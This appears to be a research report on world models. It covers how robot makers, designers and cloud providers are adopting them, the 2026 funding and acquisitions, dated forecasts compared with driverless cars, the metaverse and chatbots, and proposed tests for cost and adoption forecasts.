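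Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, is the best counterexample to the idea that robots need world models. It already works for the logistics company GXO and the industrial manufacturer Schaeffler. Agility trained it with Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). The "foundation model" in the title controls the robot's whole body rather than predicting how a scene will change. NVIDIA promotes world models, so it would have had good reason to mention its own, Cosmos, if Cosmos had been important to Digit.

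Digit shows that a robot maker can reach paying customers with a hand-written simulator, and none of the four GR00T 2 projects has yet provided equally strong evidence for a world model. World models may still be useful for robots, though, because some tasks are harder to simulate by hand than others. Learning to balance and to coordinate arms and legs takes an enormous amount of practice, which a hand-written simulator can supply for a fraction of a cent per robot-hour. Folding laundry is a different problem because cloth takes a new shape every time a robot picks it up, so it is reasonable for Nexuni to try a model trained on video of people at work.

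World Labs is also moving into robotics. In July 2026 it bought SceniX to use that company's work for training robots, according to World Labs' news listings. They also include an interview in which World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li discussed the purchase and how simulation could help robotics. Because World Labs is a model developer, the purchase adds to the supply of such tools but is not yet evidence of demand from robot makers.

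### Media, games and design

World Labs launched its first commercial product, Marble, in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* says it is intended for creative workers and architects. An architect could turn a few pictures into a building that a client can walk through on a screen, and a film-maker could look for camera angles before anyone builds a set.

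These are real uses, but not clearly uses of a world model, because Marble's static scenes do not predict the results of actions. An architect who uses Marble every day may be a customer of a world-model company without using a world model. This could change with Atlas, World Labs' newest model, which will power later versions of Marble. World Labs released Atlas to developers in November 2026, according to the headline of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*.

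The number of people who pay for Marble is also uncertain. After a panel discussion in September 2026, Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reported that the product seemed designed more to demonstrate the technology than to make money directly. That is an observer's impression, and sales figures would be better evidence. But the industry is unusually secretive. Alex de Vigan, whose company Physicl supplies data to world-model developers, said he did not know what they were building with it.

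The most promising sign for world models in design is Autodesk's $200 million investment in World Labs (Autodesk, 2026). Autodesk, which makes software for architects and engineers, also became a strategic adviser to World Labs. It could bring world models to many designers by building them into programs they already use, and many might then rely on one without having chosen it. The investment makes such a product more likely, but it doesn't yet give designers anything to use.

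Runway's revenue can be a misleading measure of demand for world models because the company offers both ordinary video generation and interactive worlds. Suppose a studio pays Runway $1,000 a month and spends $950 of it on finished clips. Counting the whole payment as world-model revenue would overstate the true figure 20-fold. The mistake is easy to make because Runway calls its interactive systems "general world models" and develops them alongside its video generators. Measuring demand for world models would require Runway to report sales of the interactive product separately, or at least the hours customers spend in it.

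Several companies now offer game-like worlds directly to the public. Google's Project Genie lets people create and play in virtual worlds, and the Chinese company PixVerse has a competing model called R1 (Osawa, *China's Response To Google's Genie*). Overworld, a small startup in Rhode Island, is building scenes such as a spooky forest that adapts as a character walks through it and handles objects. Fortune (2026) described Overworld in June and observed that world models have less obvious immediate uses than AI coding tools.

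A game studio can use a world model to sketch ideas during design or to run the finished game. Designers might generate a few minutes of a forest to decide whether a level is worth building, and if the model fails, they lose an afternoon. Running the finished game on the model means generating video for every player for as long as they play. At $3 an hour, serving 100,000 players who each play for an hour a day would cost $300,000 a day, whereas an ordinary game renders its images on hardware the player has already bought. Studios are therefore likely to use world models for sketching well before they build popular games on them, and reports that a studio "uses" one will usually refer to sketching.

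### Cloud services and open models

World models look most like infrastructure when they run in the cloud, where a developer can now start one as easily as an ordinary simulator. In October 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, introduced ready-made templates for teams working on robots and self-driving cars. They cover four simulators (Isaac Sim, MuJoCo, CARLA and AlpaSim) and NVIDIA's world model, Cosmos 3. Each is a tested set-up that an engineer can start with one command and then use with the team's own scenes and data. CoreWeave says preparing such an environment by hand can take a week.

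The company also says it chose the workloads that these teams run most often, which is mild evidence that some of them already use Cosmos 3. However, it launched the service at an NVIDIA conference, and NVIDIA makes three of the five tools, so the selection may partly reflect the two companies' partnership. The list of tools also doesn't show how many customers use each one, if any do.

Easy access can even make a team less dependent on a world model. A team that can start Cosmos 3 with one command can start Isaac Sim with another, and can drop whichever is less useful. A world model offered alongside four simulators would be hard to give up only if it did something important that the simulators could not.

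Some uses of Cosmos also fall outside the strict meaning of "world model". CoreWeave's service includes tools that use Cosmos to create varied versions of existing images and video, to label recordings and to search through them. A carmaker might turn a recording of a sunny street into a rainy one to give its software examples of both. This is useful, but the model doesn't have to predict the result of any action. A company could truthfully report that it depends on Cosmos without ever using it to simulate what a car or robot does next.

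The startup Reactor specialises in hosting world models, so some people expect enough demand to support a separate business. Its sales would be much better evidence of demand than its existence, because its customers pay to run world models rather than for a broad bundle of cloud services.

Open releases have made world models cheap to try. *ChatGPT and Claude?* (Olson, 2026) reports that NVIDIA, Alibaba and Tencent all released world models within two weeks in April 2026, and that Tencent made its HY-World 2.0 open source. A robot maker can download such a model, adapt it and keep using it even if the developer loses interest, which removes one of the main risks of building a product on somebody else's technology.

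Open models also make adoption harder to measure. A manufacturer that runs one on its own computers makes no monthly payment to the developer and may never disclose that it uses the model. Revenue could therefore easily understate the use of world models, while announcements probably exaggerate it because companies like to publicise trials.

### What download counts can show

The most useful figure for the adoption forecast would be the share of developers who use world models. Download counts are a less direct measure, and some are for other kinds of model. Docca reports that EgoHand, one of NVIDIA's open models, had more than 40,000 downloads in its first two weeks, but EgoHand is not a world model. It reconstructs the movements of a person's hands in 3D from video and does not predict how a scene will change. Robot developers can use the results as training data.

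Download counts also don't show how many developers use a model. Suppose a laboratory's automated tests download a fresh copy 20 times every working day. That laboratory adds 200 downloads in two weeks, and 200 such laboratories would account for all 40,000. Alternatively, an engineer might download a model once and share it with 50 colleagues. Without knowing which pattern is more common, nobody can convert the count into a number of users. Calculating a percentage would also require a total, such as the number of companies that sell warehouse robots, which isn't on a download page.

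The download counts come from Hugging Face, where many developers publish open models. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA, one of the largest publishers of open world models, would then own the platform that counts the downloads. The counts could still be accurate, but an independent survey of a defined group of companies would be more convincing than any number NVIDIA publishes about its own models.

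### Funding and acquisitions

Investors put a lot of money into world-model companies in 2026. World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in new funding on 18 February, from investors including AMD, Autodesk, NVIDIA and Fidelity. AMI Labs, a startup founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, announced a $1.03 billion round on 10 March, also with NVIDIA among the backers (AMI Labs, *Official launch*, 2026).

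AMD then bought World Labs in a deal that it announced on 28 September and valued at about $8.2 billion in AMD shares, as Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports. The deal closed on 13 November, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). AMD issued 14,978,322 new shares, worth about $8.0 billion at that day's closing price. The number of shares depended on AMD's average share price over the ten trading days before the deal closed, which may explain the difference from the announced value, though AMD has not commented on it.

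AMI Labs is the best example of why such sums are poor evidence of use. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion when it raised its billion, although LeMagIT notes that it had no product and had published no research under its own name. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun explains that the company begins with fundamental research and should not be expected to have a product in three months or revenue in six. Six months later it was still in a research phase. In Cadena 3's report, co-founder Michael Rabbat said little more than that the company would talk about its work when it was ready.

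Investors can accept a high valuation even if they think success is unlikely. Suppose an investor sees a 7% chance of a startup being worth $50 billion and a 93% chance of it being worth nothing. Ignoring the years of waiting, a fair price is 0.07 × $50 billion, or $3.5 billion. Someone who expects world models to fail could therefore still have paid AMI Labs' price.

AMD's purchase is a larger commitment, but it had little to do with World Labs' customers. AMD said it wanted a strong research team and a better understanding of how AI workloads are changing, so that it can design better chips. AMD had first invested in World Labs in an earlier round, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and Tom's Hardware reports that World Labs ran part of its model on AMD's chips and had become one of AMD's showcase customers. If the researchers help AMD make chips that sell better, the purchase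 could pay off even if few people ever use Marble.

The same few companies appear repeatedly in these deals. NVIDIA invested in both World Labs and AMI Labs, develops Cosmos and GR00T 2 itself, and sells the chips on which many world models run. It gains from more spending on computing whichever model succeeds, so its investments reflect confidence in the whole field rather than a judgement that a particular product has found users. Treating each funding round as independent evidence of confidence would count some investors' confidence several times.

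Totals for "world-model funding" may also grow because companies relabel themselves as world-model companies. LeBrun predicted in March that "world models" would be the next buzzword, and that within six months every company would claim to be building one to raise money.

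## When are world models expected to become standard, and how have similar forecasts fared?

Most forecasts that give a date for world models point to between 2027 and the early 2030s. They concern early steps, such as a new kind of AI architecture, a first product or a first industrial use, rather than the point at which most organisations in an industry depend on the technology. That point could come around 2031 if world models spread like chatbots, but may not come before 2040 if they spread like driverless cars.

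### Forecasts with dates

Yann LeCun made the best-known forecast at Davos in January 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, *Debating Technology*, he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures to emerge within three to five years, or between January 2028 and January 2030. He also said that within five years nobody sensible would use large language models as the central component of an AI system, which AIwire reported under the headline *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). A good research prototype could fulfil the first prediction, but the second requires companies to abandon a technology on which they have built large businesses.

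LeCun argued that language models can't do four things well: understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason, and plan complex actions. He also compared how much data a language model and a child take in. A model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly two megabytes a second reaching the visual cortex:

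Language model: 30 × 10¹² × 3 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Four years of seeing provide about as much data as nearly all the public text on the internet, and LeCun concluded from this that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can get from data. For example, a child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes of visual data but learns very little.

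His claim about reasoning has not held up well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 94% on the FrontierMath benchmark by September 2026. That month, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. His claim about the physical world has held up better, since the best robot models still miss errors as simple as a half-turned screw.

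LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* relays two statements from July 2026. LeCun told the BBC that AMI would refine its model for the rest of the year and hoped for industrial applications in 2027. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, told TechCrunch that world models complement language models and don't replace them. LeBrun's statement doesn't strictly contradict LeCun's forecast, since a language model could survive as a minor part of a larger system, but it makes the complete displacement of language models by 2030 look less likely.

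FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the median date for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface at May 2028, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat frontier language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028, but only a system released by AMI would count, which lowers the probability. FutureSearch's forecaster admits to believing in language models, which may have influenced the numbers. Cadena 3 reported that an AMI co-founder wrote in a September email that the company had no plans to announce products or timetables.

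Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said in March 2025 that humanoid robots were less than five years from wide use in factories. This is at best an indirect forecast for world models, since a humanoid trained in a hand-written simulator can reach paying customers, as Agility's Digit has. In January 2026 Huang said that the "ChatGPT moment" had arrived for physical AI, which acts through robots and vehicles.

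Other forecasters compare world models to early language models. Moritz Baier-Lentz, who invests in several companies in the field, told the Wall Street Journal that the technology is at the stage of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, according to the Greek news site iefimerida (2026). The Chinese outlet Huxiu, in *世界是个什么模型？* (2026), makes almost the same comparison and expects commercial use to take another five to ten years.

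| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Financial interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun, January 2025 | A new AI paradigm emerges | 2028 to January 2030 | Led research on the alternative at Meta, and now chairs AMI Labs |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Language models are no longer the central component of AI systems | January 2030 | The same |
| Huang, March 2025 | Factories widely use humanoid robots | March 2030 | NVIDIA sells chips and software for robots |
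| LeBrun, March 2026 | AI firms relabel themselves as world-model companies | September 2026 | Runs AMI Labs, which competes with them for funding |
| LeCun, July 2026 | AMI's model has industrial uses (a hope) | 2027 | Chairs AMI Labs |
| FutureSearch, August 2026 | AMI's first public release | May 2028 | Sells forecasting, and competes with AMI only loosely |
| Huxiu, August 2026 | Commercial use of world models | 2031 to 2036 | A news outlet drawing partly on investors |

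The earliest forecast is in *월드모델이 가상과 현실의 장벽을 허물다* (2026), an article from the Korean outlet OhmyNews. It reports that researchers including Wang Xiaogang see early 2027 as a turning point, after which the market for physical AI will grow explosively. The same article includes a market forecast with much slower growth, from $430 billion in 2030 to $1.6 trillion in 2040, or about 14% a year. Those totals cover far more than world models.

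Several prominent supporters give no date. The French data-protection authority CNIL reports in *From language models to world models* that Fei-Fei Li calls spatial intelligence the next frontier of AI. Li co-founded World Labs, so she has a financial interest. Lee and Keyserling (2026) of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute argue for world models in *When AI Learns How the World Works*, but they expect investment in them to remain a fraction of total AI spending in the near term. Milligan, writing for the research firm Verdantix in *The World Cup Is Now, Are World Models Next?* (2026), distinguishes three uses. Companies already use world models in production to generate synthetic training environments, and a few use them to run autonomous machines on sites such as construction projects, but general-purpose systems that can work anywhere with little retraining remain "commercially distant".

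### LeBrun's prediction after six months

LeBrun's March prediction of mass relabelling was largely right about startups looking for investors, especially in China, but wrong as a literal claim about every company.

By August about 100 Chinese companies said they were working on world models, according to Huxiu. A partner at a leading venture capital firm told the outlet that no more than three to five startups really were. The partner counted only those that pretrain their own model from scratch, which costs around 100 million yuan a run. That test is strict, because it excludes robot makers that adapt someone else's open model and may be making good use of it. By that test, a count of self-described developers could be 20 to 30 times too high.

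Some companies changed how they described themselves between funding rounds. The robotics startup Wujie Dongli spoke of a "general brain" in November 2025 and of a "latent-space world model" in June 2026. A Suzhou company that set out in 2024 to turn users' photos into 3D models also became a world-model startup. One investor said that such companies had kept the same teams, technology and customers, and had changed only the name of their field in funding documents. An adviser suggested to the founder of an AI app that the app's user data might make it a "prediction model".

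LeBrun did not predict how quickly the label would lose its value. Huxiu found that some projects were already replacing "world model" with "physical AI" in the second half of the year. In November, QbitAI's *资本正在撤离“世界模型”* ("Capital Is Withdrawing from 'World Models'", 2026) reported that investors had begun turning such projects away over the summer. Leading funds still wanted to back only a handful of startups. None of the investors rejected the technology outright, and teams with research results or real applications could still raise money.

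The number of companies that describe themselves as world-model companies rose in 2026, although reliance on world models grew little. That number may well fall in 2027 even if more robot makers and carmakers rely on world models.

### The case for fast adoption

Supporters' main argument is that world models reduce the need to record examples of physical work on real robots, which is slow and expensive. This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* describes world models as a simpler route to cheap and abundant data. In *Runway* (2026), an essay he co-wrote for a newsletter his company sponsors, Runway co-chief executive Anastasis Germanidis argues that robot data is limited while video is practically infinite. A developer can therefore train a model on video first and add a small amount of robot data later.

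Critics reply that most video doesn't record motor commands or forces, and iefimerida notes that data that includes them is much scarcer and more expensive. NVIDIA's latent actions partly solve this problem, but some physical properties, such as the weight of a closed box, can't be inferred from a picture.

The kind of data also matters. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about LeJEPA, a model that learns compressed descriptions of what it sees. Let z be the true hidden variables of a scene, such as the position and speed of an object. Under certain conditions, the model learns a description h with

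h = Qz

where Q is a rotation. In other words, the model recovers the real variables and changes only the axes along which it measures them. Planning with h then gives the same actions as planning with z. The conditions are demanding, however. The hidden variables must follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the data must explore the possible states roughly evenly.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When the training data covered the joint angles evenly, the model's description accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, it never accounted for more than 50%. Recordings of factory work are much more like the second case, because skilled workers and robots repeat a narrow set of successful movements. A model may therefore learn less from a million hours of such video than the number of hours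 suggests.

Another argument for fast adoption is that developers can build many products on one base model. Within about a month in the autumn of 2026, Runway presented a model for software interfaces, a robot model called Praxis-1 and a prototype operating system, all built on the same base with different further training. According to Inc. Russia, Odyssey says a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough for its Odyssey-3 model to control several robot arms. The arms also recovered from failed grasps that did not appear in the demonstrations. If results like these hold up, each new use will need much less work than the one before.

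But a shared base speeds up development more than deployment. Odyssey's public preview offers only interactive environments, and the company has more work to do before customers can use it for robotics. A robot maker that starts from a shared model must still test its own gripper, cameras and safety systems. A fault in the base model could also affect every product built on it.

Supporters also expect costs to fall. According to EconomyUp's *Word model e world model* (2026), the startup Decart spent tens of millions of dollars on chips and data-centre space for its interactive worlds, then built its own tools to run them on less hardware. Buyers are now drawn to those tools rather than the worlds. Their interest suggests that costs can fall a long way but are still a serious obstacle. Lower costs help most where people already want the product, but a factory won't use a robot that drops things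 just because it costs less.

### The case for slow adoption

Sceptics point first to physical errors. The essay *Right Once Drift Wrong* argues that every world model released so far stops resembling the real world almost as soon as it starts running. OhmyNews describes a particularly harmful error, in which a video model makes a robot's mistake look better than it was, for example by showing a simulated robot catching a cup in mid-air after dropping it. This probably happens because videos of successful catches are more common than videos of clumsy robots. A robot trained on such scenes learns that a loose grip is good enough.

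Developers reply that they are reducing these errors and that many uses don't need long predictions. Current Robotics designed its model CurrentWorld-0 not to correct failures in this way. A robot that looks at the real scene again after each movement needs only a second or two of accurate prediction, so drift over several minutes may not matter. But progress is hard to judge from the companies' own scores. Odyssey reported 66.1 points for Odyssey-3 on Physics-IQ Verified after generating eight videos for each task and selecting one. Without that selection, the model averaged 63.4 over four runs.

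Safety validation could delay adoption even if world models' predictions improve. Milligan argues that in factories, refineries and warehouses, detailed digital copies of the site combined with physics simulators are often good enough, and easier to certify under safety standards. An inspector can check an equation for braking distance but has no comparable way to check billions of learned parameters.

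This objection applies mainly to world models that control a machine. A carmaker that uses one to generate difficult test scenes doesn't have to certify the generator in the same way, because the tests can supplement the existing evidence of safety. That is a good reason to expect adoption in testing to come years before adoption in control. It also means many early users could give up their world models fairly easily.

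Physical machines also spread more slowly than software. In The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models* (2026), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warns that a breakthrough in world models would give the United States the "brain" without the supply chains for the hardware. A warehouse that bought robots last year is unlikely to replace them just because a better model has come out.

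Alberto Taiuti, whose company Reactor hosts world models, told Inc. Russia that running the models in the cloud gives robots access to powerful chips without new hardware in each machine and lets a company upgrade its whole fleet at once. This works well for planning and testing, but fast control is harder because a robot that needs 15 commands a second has only 67 milliseconds for each, including the trip over the network. Robots that lack the hands or motors for a task would also still need physical upgrades.

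The strongest reason to expect slow adoption in tidy, predictable places is probably that existing simulators already work well there. Milligan replies that world models have the advantage on construction sites, in mines and on public roads, where conditions change too quickly for anyone to model them by hand. Adoption may therefore begin in the hardest environments, where mistakes are also most dangerous.

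### Driverless cars, the metaverse and chatbots

Earlier forecasts show how often people have confused a working demonstration with widespread use.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016: autonomous cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People still drove almost all of them |
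| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
| Gartner, February 2022: 25% of people will spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse | 2026 | Far fewer do |

Brin's forecast was the best of these. Waymo let selected Phoenix residents ride with a safety driver from 2017, so a generous judge might count his forecast as correct. By the stricter standard of a driverless car open to the public, Waymo took eight years rather than five. The forecasts about scale did much worse. Fourteen years after Brin's forecast, Waymo's cars cover about 200 million miles a year, less than 0.01% of the more than three trillion that Americans drive. Its engineers had to handle rare events, prove that the cars were safe, map new cities and pay for vehicles, and good software removed only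 some of those delays.

Gartner's metaverse forecast failed for a different reason. The headsets and virtual worlds existed, but most people did not want to spend an hour a day in them. Taken literally, the forecast required about two billion daily users. Roblox, one of the most popular virtual worlds, reported around 150 million in late 2025, or about 7% of that. Huxiu reports that some metaverse and simulation projects from 2023 now raise money under the world-model label.

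Chatbots followed a third pattern. In 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that they would revolutionise computing for everybody, but chatbots were clumsy then and most people ignored them. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. By early 2024, 65% of the organisations in a McKinsey survey said they regularly used generative AI. Wald recalls warning Congress about language models before ChatGPT came out, and being ignored.

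Chatbots could spread quickly because anyone with a phone or computer could try one and users could correct the mistakes. LeCun made a similar point at Davos, comparing language models to driving assistants whose output a person has to check. A warehouse robot's mistakes are harder to correct than a chatbot's bad paragraph, because a dropped pallet can injure someone.

### Have forecasters been too cautious about AI?

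Benjamin Todd scored AI forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. These results are evidence against adding several years to every AI prediction because of the failures of driverless cars and the metaverse.

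Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Many forecasters expected AI systems to handle tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but the systems did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.

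Forecasts of AI use were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

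So the forecasts erred more about what AI can do than about how much people use it. None of the results concerns robots or other physical systems, so they are only weak evidence that forecasts for world models are too cautious. If Todd's rule for company leaders applied to world models, the industrial use AMI hopes for by the end of 2027 could come as late as autumn 2030.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports smaller errors for one-year forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Forecasters may therefore do reasonably well one year ahead but fall behind over longer periods, as small errors in the growth rate compound.

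The researcher Nicholas Carlini found another problem, overconfidence, when he asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of the readers could be right. People who expected rapid progress and people who didn't were both overconfident. Given this, FutureSearch's range of almost four years for a single product release seems sensible.

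Todd also says he underestimated progress because going from 2% to 4% looks trivial, even though on a steep growth curve it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters could make the same mistake about adoption. If 2% of robot makers depended on a world model today and the share doubled every year, half of them would do so in about 4.6 years, or by mid-2031. The 2% share and the doubling rate are both invented, and nobody has measured either. But low use in 2026 doesn't by itself rule out majority use five years later.

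### Which case do world models resemble?

Different uses of world models resemble different earlier technologies. A designer sketching a game level can run the model in a browser and throw away a bad result, much like someone using a chatbot. Driving simulation has some of the same advantages, because carmakers already test software in simulation and can run a world model on ordinary data-centre chips. Robots in homes and factories are more like driverless cars, since they need hardware, safety evidence and reliable behaviour in rare situations. Virtual worlds for the public could, like the metaverse, lose people's interest even if the technology works.

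The expected date changes by a decade or more depending on the comparison. ChatGPT came out three years and nine months after GPT-2's release in February 2019, and the McKinsey survey found majority use about five years after that release. If world models in August 2026 were where GPT-2 was in 2019, as Baier-Lentz suggests, the same intervals would put a breakthrough product in May 2030 and majority use in about August 2031. Google's driverless cars developed more slowly. The first driverless public service came eight years after 2012, and such cars were still far from a majority after 14 years. If robots with world models are now where Google's cars were in 2012, those intervals would put the first comparable service in 2034 and leave the robots far from majority use in 2040.

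| If world models follow | Breakthrough product or service | Majority use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 2030 | About 2031 |
| Driverless cars | 2034 | After 2040 |
| The metaverse | Products exist but few people want them | Never, or much later under another name |

The starting points are debatable. Someone who thinks robots today are where driverless cars were in 2020, with a few paying customers, would move the dates in the second row forward by eight years. The comparison with GPT-2 is also generous, because people remember GPT-2 mainly for what came after it, and many technologies that looked equally promising never led to a success like ChatGPT. Huxiu starts from almost the same comparison but gives five to ten years, which implies that world models will reach the market more slowly than language models did. McKinsey's question about regular use is also a much easier test than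 whether an organisation could manage without the technology.

Combining these cases into a single date can give a misleadingly precise answer. If a forecaster gives the chatbot pattern a 51% chance, the driverless-car pattern 39% and the metaverse pattern 10%, the median date for majority use is about 2031. Moving just two percentage points from chatbots to driverless cars pushes the median past 2040. Separate dates for driving simulation, factory robots and design tools would avoid most of this problem, because it is much clearer which comparison fits each one.

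## What would prove these forecasts wrong?

The cost forecast would be in serious doubt if, at the end of 2028, it still cost more than a tenth of today's price to match a score that AI models first reached in late 2026. The adoption forecast would fail if, at its deadline, most makers of driving software or robots could still drop world models without delaying a product. Researchers already collect most of the data needed to check the cost forecast, but nobody runs the surveys that would settle the adoption forecast.

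The table lists tests for both forecasts. Altman set the 100-fold threshold, and the 2.5-fold threshold is Gartner's minimum rate applied over two years. The other thresholds and dates are proposals. The tests measure falls in cost from December 2026, except for Altman's forecast, which dates from January 2026.

| Claim | Quantity | Data source | The claim fails if | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
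| AI becomes ten times cheaper again | Lowest cost per question at a score first reached in late 2026 | Epoch AI's test runs and public price lists | Cost falls less than 10-fold | December 2028 |
| The 13-fold yearly rate continues | The same | The same | Cost falls less than 25-fold | December 2028 |
| GPT-5.2's level becomes 100 times cheaper (Altman) | Lowest cost per task at GPT-5.2's scores | The same | Cost falls less than 100-fold | December 2027 |
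| Serving a model becomes cheaper | Cost of running one fixed open-weight model | Chip rents and independent speed tests | Cost falls less than 2.5-fold | December 2028 |
| Long agent tasks become cheaper | Cost per finished program, including failed attempts | Long software tests with large budgets | Cost falls less than 10-fold | December 2028 |
| World models are standard in driving | Share of driving-software developers that depend on one | Independent survey (not yet in existence) | The share is half or less | December 2029 |
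| World models are standard in warehouse robots | Share of robot makers that depend on one | The same | The share is half or less | December 2031 |
| World models predict real results | Average gap between predicted and real success rates | Trials on real robots | The gap exceeds 5 points | December 2029 |
| World models replace hand-written simulators | Share of robot makers that released a product without using a simulator | Independent survey | The share is below a quarter | December 2031 |
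| Robots need world models | Gain in success rate from training with one | Side-by-side trials with equal budgets | The gain is below 10 points | December 2029 |

### How long to wait

A deadline must be late enough for inference costs, falling at the forecast rate, to drop by the forecast amount. The table below applies each rate from December 2026.

| Times cheaper per year | Where the rate comes from | Time to a tenfold fall | Fall by December 2028 |
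| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Epoch AI's average | 11 months | 169-fold |
| 5 | Low end of the range from Gundlach and colleagues | 17 months | 25-fold |
| 3 | Their estimate for algorithms alone | 25 months | 9-fold |
| 1.6 | Gartner's minimum for a model of fixed size | 59 months | 2.6-fold |

Any rate of decline above about 3.2-fold a year would cut costs tenfold by December 2028. Passing the tenfold test would therefore not show that the 13-fold rate had continued, so that rate has its own threshold of 25.

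Even a correct forecast can fail a test through bad luck. If the true rate is 13-fold, the forecast-error model of Farmer and Lafond gives a 1% to 8% chance of missing the tenfold threshold and a 6% to 17% chance of missing the 25-fold threshold, depending on how noisy costs are. A check after one year would be much less reliable, because a single late product release could change the result.

### A test that developers can't train for

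A benchmark is most useful here if its questions are newly generated for every check, so that nobody can practise on them. Epoch AI runs several tests itself, including Mystery Game Puzzles and the software test MirrorCode, but that doesn't guarantee new questions. It also runs GPQA Diamond, whose questions have been public for years.

The procedure could work like this:

1. In December 2026, testers choose a score that a model on public sale has only just reached, and find the cheapest model and settings that reach it.
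2. They record the cost per question at list prices, counting every token the model bills for.
3. In December 2027 and December 2028, they repeat the search with new questions.
4. Each time, they also run an open-weight model from 2026, to check whether the new questions are harder than the old ones.

The test includes an open-weight model because a company can withdraw a closed one. If that model scored 60% in 2026 and scores 55% on the new questions, the new questions are harder and the testers should lower the target score to match. The prices should also have lasted at least a month, so that a short promotion doesn't count. For example, OpenAI's discount on OpenRouter in summer 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

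The more cheap models are tested, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. Suppose scores have a standard error of three points and ten cheap models each have a true score three points below the target. Each still has a 16% chance of passing, so there is an 82% chance that at least one does. If a model has to pass twice, on different questions, the chance that at least one succeeds drops to about 22%.

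A single score can't show whether AI's costs are falling more slowly overall, because the cost of reaching a score normally falls fastest when the score is new. If the rate slows evenly over two years, as in the earlier calculation, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and ninefold in the second. Someone who saw only those two figures might mistake this normal pattern for a dramatic slowdown. A better test would be to choose a new score every December and compare the first-year falls. If the cost of reaching the 2026 scores fell 37-fold in their first year and the cost of reaching the 2028 scores fell only fivefold, that would be evidence of an overall slowdown.

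### How much data would reveal a slowdown?

A few slow quarters can be chance. As before, K is the standard deviation of the quarterly change in log cost. Let δ be the difference between the old and new rates of decline, in log points a quarter. The number of new quarters needed is roughly

n = (2.49 × K / δ)²

The factor of 2.49 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real slowdown. If the yearly rate drops from 13-fold to 5-fold, δ is (ln 13 − ln 5) / 4, which is about 0.24. With K at 0.3, n is just under 10 quarters.

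| K per quarter | 13-fold slows to 5-fold | 13-fold slows to 3-fold | 13-fold slows to 1.6-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2 quarters | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |
| 0.3 | 10 quarters | 5 quarters | 3 quarters |
| 0.5 | 28 quarters | 12 quarters | 6 quarters |

With realistic noise, a collapse to Gartner's rate would be visible within about a year and a half, but a drop to a fivefold rate could go unnoticed for two and a half to seven years.

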